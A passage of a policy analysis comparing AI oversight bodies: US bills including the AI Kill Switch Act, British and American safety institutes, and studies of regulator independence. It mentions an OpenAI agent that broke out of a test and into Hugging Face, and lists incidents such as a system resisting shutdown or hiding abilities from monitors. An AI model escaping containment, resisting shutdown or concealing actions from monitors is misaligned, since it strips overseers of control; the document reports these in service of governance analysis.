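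The wording of the ban would add to the secretary's discretion. The bill would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release credits today's models with automating research, so the leading companies might be breaking the law from the first day. Reason, a libertarian magazine, dislikes the whole idea, but it is right about this. If everyone is in breach, whoever enforces the law can choose whom to punish, which is what Ball fears about a chokepoint.

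*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies have endorsed it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that builds better AI.

### A shutdown power for Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act would concentrate only the power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

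If the secretary decides that such an incident has happened, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the department could order the company to slow or shut down the system. The text in U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts four kinds of incident:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage
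- a system hides an ability or action from the mechanisms meant to monitor it
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The act deals with political control better than the Department of Artificial Intelligence would. The secretary would have to point to an incident, send Congress a report and defend the order in a federal appeals court. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but would have to obey in the meantime. Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day.

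It is much weaker on detecting the danger. The department would depend heavily on the company's own report, and it doesn't have a team like the British institute's. Consulting the commerce secretary might help, because the testing centre is part of the commerce department, but the text doesn't require anyone to ask the centre.

The act also might not cover the event that drew attention to it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's breach began in a test, with an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion stopped applying when the agent got out, since the act defines red-teaming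 as happening in a controlled environment. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI was offering the model to others.

The revenue test has another gap. It covers a company that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would leave out a model in the year of its release, because the model had earned nothing the year before. Homeland Security would probably need to update the definitions, which it could do by rule.

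### Other American designs

Some proposals give priority to expertise. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would have the secretary of energy set up a testing programme for advanced AI, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that look after America's nuclear weapons, so it already has supercomputers and staff with security clearances. Using them addresses the shortage of experts without creating a new agency. The department also promotes American energy and science, but it has less at stake in AI sales than the Commerce Department does.

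Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

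For anyone worried about shared data, the evaluators inside the companies are the most useful part of the proposal. They could see what a company chose to leave out of its report, so a second reviewer could catch what the first one missed. But they might also adopt the company's views, a familiar problem with inspectors who spend years at one site. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, a power to block training could be used before a model is released. It would also be a single point of control, so it would matter a great deal who held it and which court could overrule them. Amodei also runs a company that could afford these measures more easily than a new competitor could.

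| Design | Protection from lobbying and political control | Second check on mistakes | Knowledge of particular fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Little, since the president picks the secretary | An advisory board | Little, unless it hires for it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A narrow power, with appeals and reports to Congress | Two other officials and a court | Some, in protecting critical infrastructure |
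| Amodei's outline | Depends on who holds the blocking power | Outside testers and resident evaluators | Little, since it concerns frontier developers |
| Hadfield and Clark's private regulators | Several targets, but one licensing office | Government audits | Good, if regulators specialise |
| Ball's private certifiers | Several targets, and joining is optional | Government oversight | Little, since it concerns frontier developers |

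The American states are another check, which Congress could keep or remove. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, grew out of their draft Great American AI Act. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reports. An outline that Trahan published on 19 November would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, also wants states to be able to go further than federal rules, and has said he would reject a bill that prevents this.

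Developers reasonably object to fifty sets of rules. But if federal law set only a minimum standard, New York's financial regulator could still demand an incident report within 72 hours if a federal agency lost interest. It might not be able to if federal law also limited what states could require. The states would be a better second check if they had some information of their own, because at the moment they would mostly be reading the same company's account as the federal agency.

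## Whether institutional form explains the differences

The proposals for an AI department, a shutdown power or licensed private regulators all assume that reorganising government can make AI safer. Testing this would require knowing what the same government, dealing with the same developers, would have achieved with a different kind of body, which nobody can observe. The best substitute would be a case where a body's form changed for reasons unrelated to safety and developers then changed what they did. Even the 1996 removal of the US aviation regulator's duty to promote aviation is not such a case, because Congress acted after a crash that probably made everyone more careful anyway.

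### Why simple comparisons mislead

About a dozen governments have a safety institute or something similar, and the oldest institutes are only three years old. The effective sample is even smaller, because the most important models come from the same few companies.

Governments also choose the form that suits their politics. A government worried about AI may fund an institute well, press companies in private and buy models cautiously in the same year. If developers then behave better, the institute will get some credit for what the government's other efforts achieved. A body may also work differently from what its legal form suggests. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent in practice, whether from politicians or the industry.

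Spending can mislead in the opposite direction, because governments spend more after something goes wrong. Britain announced more money for its institute in October 2026, after concern had grown over security incidents during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A researcher who compared spending with incidents year by year would see them rise together and might conclude that institutes do harm.

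Credit is hard to assign even for a single decision. The institute's letter was one influence on the principles that Burnham proposed on 30 November, but Byrne says that many of them were in his committee's report, published a fortnight earlier. The Straits Times reports that Burnham also told MPs of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. The letter, the report or the attack could have persuaded the prime minister to act.

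### The British and American institutes since 2023

The most informative comparison is between Britain and the United States. Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023. IAPS identifies research, standards and cooperation as the core functions of both, with safety evaluations at the centre. Neither had regulatory powers, so a difference in powers can't explain why they diverged.

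| | 2023–24 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money, Britain | £100m to start | £66m a year | A further £120m announced |
| Money, United States | Up to $10m for fiscal 2024 | About the same | $10m a year, plus a loan |
| Leadership, Britain | First director | Interim director from September | Two directors in post |
| Leadership, United States | First director | First director left in February | Acting head, after two directors left |
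| Publication, Britain | Tests of American models | Tests of American models | Tests of American and Chinese models |
| Publication, United States | Tests of American models, with Britain | Tests of Chinese models | Tests of Chinese models |
| Access, Britain | Voluntary and uneven | Voluntary | Lost for 17 days, then restored |
| Access, United States | Agreements with two developers | Agreements with two developers | Agreements with five developers |

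In July 2026 the British institute had almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. That is nearly twice as much money per employee. The gap is likely to widen, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million, or about $161 million. Even spread over four years, the increase alone would be four times the American centre's annual allocation each year.

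Both bodies have lost leaders. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, weeks after the change of president. In Britain, Jade Leung stepped down as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, both full-time jobs, at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. Counting departures would make the two bodies look more alike than they are, because Leung stayed on as the British institute's vice-chair, whereas the White House removed Collin Burns from the American centre after four days.

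The publication record is the most useful part of the comparison because the American institute's record changed without any change in its form or budget. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. The American institute was then part of NIST, with no statutory basis and a budget of about $10 million a year. All of that was still true in 2026, but by then its published evaluations of named models covered only Chinese models.

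Britain's AI Security Institute kept publishing on American models and also covered Chinese ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American centre's own report on GLM-5.2 reached a similar conclusion, so both institutes could evidently publish on Chinese models in 2026.

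The American centre did better on access, gaining agreements while the British institute temporarily lost early access. But access didn't bring the centre much influence. Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6, as it had been with the controls on Mythos and Fable.

### What best explains the divergence

The lack of a statute can't explain the American result by itself, because the British institute doesn't have one either. It has survived three prime ministers, a change of governing party and the abolition of its department. But none of those governments is known to have ordered it to stop publishing, so its record shows how a body without a statute does in fairly friendly conditions. A statute would probably matter more under a government that wanted the body to do less.

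The reporting line explains little, because both the British institute and the American centre moved closer to the head of government in 2026. In Britain, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote directly to Burnham. American staff were asked to report informally to a White House office some months after officials had reportedly paused the centre's publications. Formal location may matter less than personal connections. The British institute's website still placed it in the abolished science department in late November, yet its letter reached the prime minister within a day. De Zoete had been Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, which may have helped.

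Money explains some of the difference in output, and may be one reason developers' documents in 2026 credited British testers, and not American ones, with finding flaws. But a small budget didn't cause the White House to remove Burns, and pausing reports saved almost nothing. The American institute had also published tests of American models in 2024 on a similar budget.

Political will fits the timing best. The American centre's budget, host agency and legal status changed little between 2024 and 2026, but the president and the centre's mandate changed. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens by describing a race and adds, "We intend to win it." Burnham's stated priority is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

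It would be circular to infer a government's will from how it treats its institute and then use that will to explain the treatment. Earlier actions are better evidence. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and his commerce secretary gave the centre its duty to oppose foreign regulation a year before the pause on publishing.

Political will also needs explaining. Countries may find it easier to publish bad news about another country's industry. Most leading developers are American, so a damaging report about GPT-6 would hurt an American company, while for Britain it would mostly be bad news about a foreign one. Google DeepMind is based in London, so if the British institute is as blunt about Google's models as about OpenAI's, national self-interest becomes a less convincing explanation for its openness.

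Britain is also gaining more reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. The October package that gave the institute more money also put £60 million into a state fund for British AI companies and included a new biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so the government will depend on contributions from companies its institute tests.

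The companies' wishes don't easily explain the American case, though. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may prefer a friendly voluntary tester to a regulator, but that would give it a reason to want a stronger centre, and the administration did little to strengthen it.

The most plausible explanation is that political priorities caused the divergence and that the American centre's form did little to protect it from them. A comparison of two countries can't establish how much protection a statute would have provided. South Korea's institute has a statutory basis, so it would offer a much better test if a future Korean government disliked its findings.

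### Twelve national audits

EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a larger comparison, supports the view that creating a body doesn't ensure it does much. It combines work by the national audit offices of 12 countries, including France, Israel, Italy and Poland, between May 2024 and December 2025. The audit covers how prepared governments are to use AI themselves, so it provides little information about frontier developers.

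All nine countries that answered the question had a dedicated body overseeing AI regulation, but only five of ten had published AI guidelines. Two of nine required developers to check public-use AI systems for bias before deployment, and three of ten had mandatory cybersecurity protocols and training for people working on AI projects.

The presence of a dedicated body can't explain why some of these countries had guidelines and others didn't, because every country that answered had such a body. Differences in the bodies' resources may explain it. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts, and fewer than half had a defined AI budget. Timing may also matter, because governments can appoint a responsible authority faster than they can write good rules. Six of ten countries had started work on further guidelines because of the EU AI Act, and some bodies that looked inactive in 2025 may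 simply have been new.

With so few answers, one country can change a result by ten percentage points or more. The auditors also recorded whether guidelines existed, which is much easier to establish than whether officials followed them.

### Independence and quality in competition authorities

Competition authorities, which police cartels and mergers, have existed long enough to study statistically. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, studied those in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They counted an authority as a new case when its design changed, giving 46 cases and 315 yearly observations.

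Koop and Hanretty scored formal independence using 18 features of each authority's legal design, such as how long its head serves and when politicians can dismiss that person. To measure quality, they used ratings of one to five stars from the Global Competition Review, a trade publication. It surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities, and its editors then adjust the ratings using other information. The ratings cover how well an authority investigates and reasons. Koop and Hanretty did not use market outcomes as a measure because those depend on much more than regulation.

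Their statistical model gives each authority an unobserved quality score:

$$y_i^* = x_i\beta + \eta_c + \varepsilon_i$$

$x_i$ stands for the authority's features, such as independence and staff, and $\beta$ for the weight of each. $\eta_c$ represents unmeasured reasons why some countries do better than others, and $\varepsilon_i$ is chance. An authority's rating rises by half a star each time its score passes a threshold.

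An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of getting at least four stars. Raising its independence from the average to the top fifth increased that chance to just over 40%. Broader legal powers, such as the ability to open investigations and impose fines, had a similar effect. Both increased the chance more than adding 100 staff did, even though half the observations came from authorities with fewer than 100 people working on competition.

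More formal accountability to politicians was associated with lower quality, and a comparable increase lowered the chance of four stars to 11.6%. This is a weak argument for freeing an AI body from scrutiny, because the accountability provisions were mostly routine duties to send politicians plans, budgets and reports, and the effect was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Koop and Hanretty also note that accountability matters for democratic legitimacy, regardless of its effect on quality.

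In the same study, authorities that devoted a larger share of their staff to competition did not get clearly better ratings, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit from specialising. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against giving an AI agency only one job.

Applying these results to AI institutes requires caution, mainly because Koop and Hanretty excluded competition authorities that were part of a ministry. They compared more independent agencies with less independent ones, and most safety institutes would not have qualified for the sample. The results also include large exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had four or five stars despite low formal independence, while Mexico's reformed commission had the highest independence score in the sample and only three stars.

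Selection may have inflated the effect too. The model assumes that a country's unmeasured strengths are unrelated to how independent its authority is. If well-run countries both write better laws and run better agencies, the estimated effect of independence will include some of the benefit of being well run. Koop and Hanretty controlled for each government's general effectiveness, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

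Legal independence also has to affect how an agency behaves before it can improve outcomes. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) describe a chain from formal independence to actual independence, then to decisions and outcomes. They studied the first link in Western Europe, using appointments of agencies' chief executives to estimate actual independence. Their later paper cites this study as evidence that formal independence tends to increase actual independence in established democracies. This is compatible with Gilardi and Maggetti's conclusion, because a tendency allows exceptions.

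Carrigan and Poole (2015) argue that independence from politicians helps regulators develop deeper expertise and make more durable policy, but raises concerns about accountability and capture by the industry. Koop and Hanretty did not measure independence from industry, and they expect capture to be a much bigger problem for regulators of a single sector. A body that oversees half a dozen frontier developers is a fairly extreme case of such a regulator. Protecting it only from ministers would therefore probably not double its chance of doing good work.

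### The four kinds of body compared

| Kind of body | Expertise | Access to models | Power to compel | Independence | Documented effect on developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI minister | Borrowed from departments and institutes | Mostly through an institute | Can propose laws | None from the government | None clearly due to the post |
| Safety institute | High in Britain and the US, limited elsewhere | Voluntary, often before release | Usually none | Low, since ministers can usually redirect it | OpenAI and Anthropic repaired safeguards |
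| Coordinating office | Borrowed from other agencies | Through other agencies | Usually none | Low, since it relies on a political leader | None clearly due to the office |
| Sectoral regulator | High in its field, uneven in AI | Mostly products already in use | Strong within its field | Varies, often with a basis in statute | Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips |

The last column partly reflects what outsiders can see. Anyone can see that a taxi no longer uses the freeway, but the public usually learns of a repaired safeguard only if the developer mentions it. Ministers and coordinating offices also work through other bodies, so they may deserve credit for effects listed in another row. The European AI Office doesn't fit any of the four rows because it both evaluates models and has legal powers over developers. Its formal requests got companies to disclose more information, but no public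 evidence yet links those requests to a safer model.

### Data for a better test

The most useful new data would be a dated record of every flaw that a government tester reports to a developer, including how serious the flaw was, whether the company already knew about it, when the company repaired it and when it released the model. An auditor could keep the details confidential until they were safe to publish. Researchers could then compare flaws of similar severity to check whether companies repair them faster when the body reporting them has legal powers.

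An experiment would provide stronger evidence. An institute that can't test every model before release could choose some at random for early testing, then test all of them afterwards. Suppose early testing cut the share of models with a serious weakness from 60% to 40%. Researchers would need nearly 200 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The British institute studied about 15 systems a year in its first two years, so the experiment would take roughly 13 years at that pace. Randomising individual safeguards or types of attack would give researchers many more cases.

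After the British institute lost pre-release access in September, Anthropic and OpenAI released four models without its tests, for reasons that apparently had nothing to do with how safe the models were. This created a small natural experiment. The institute could now test the models' original safeguards and compare them with those of models it examined before release. Because the White House wanted American agencies to test new models first, the comparison would mainly measure what a second government tester adds. It would be inexpensive, though four models are too few to settle the question.

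Researchers could also study how institutions affect reporting by comparing the reports that one developer sends to different states. From January 2027, a company may have to report the same incident to both New York and California, with a much shorter deadline in New York. If both states published when each report arrived and what follow-up questions officials asked, researchers could see whether the shorter deadline produced earlier warnings and whether New York's financial supervisors got answers that California's emergency office did not.
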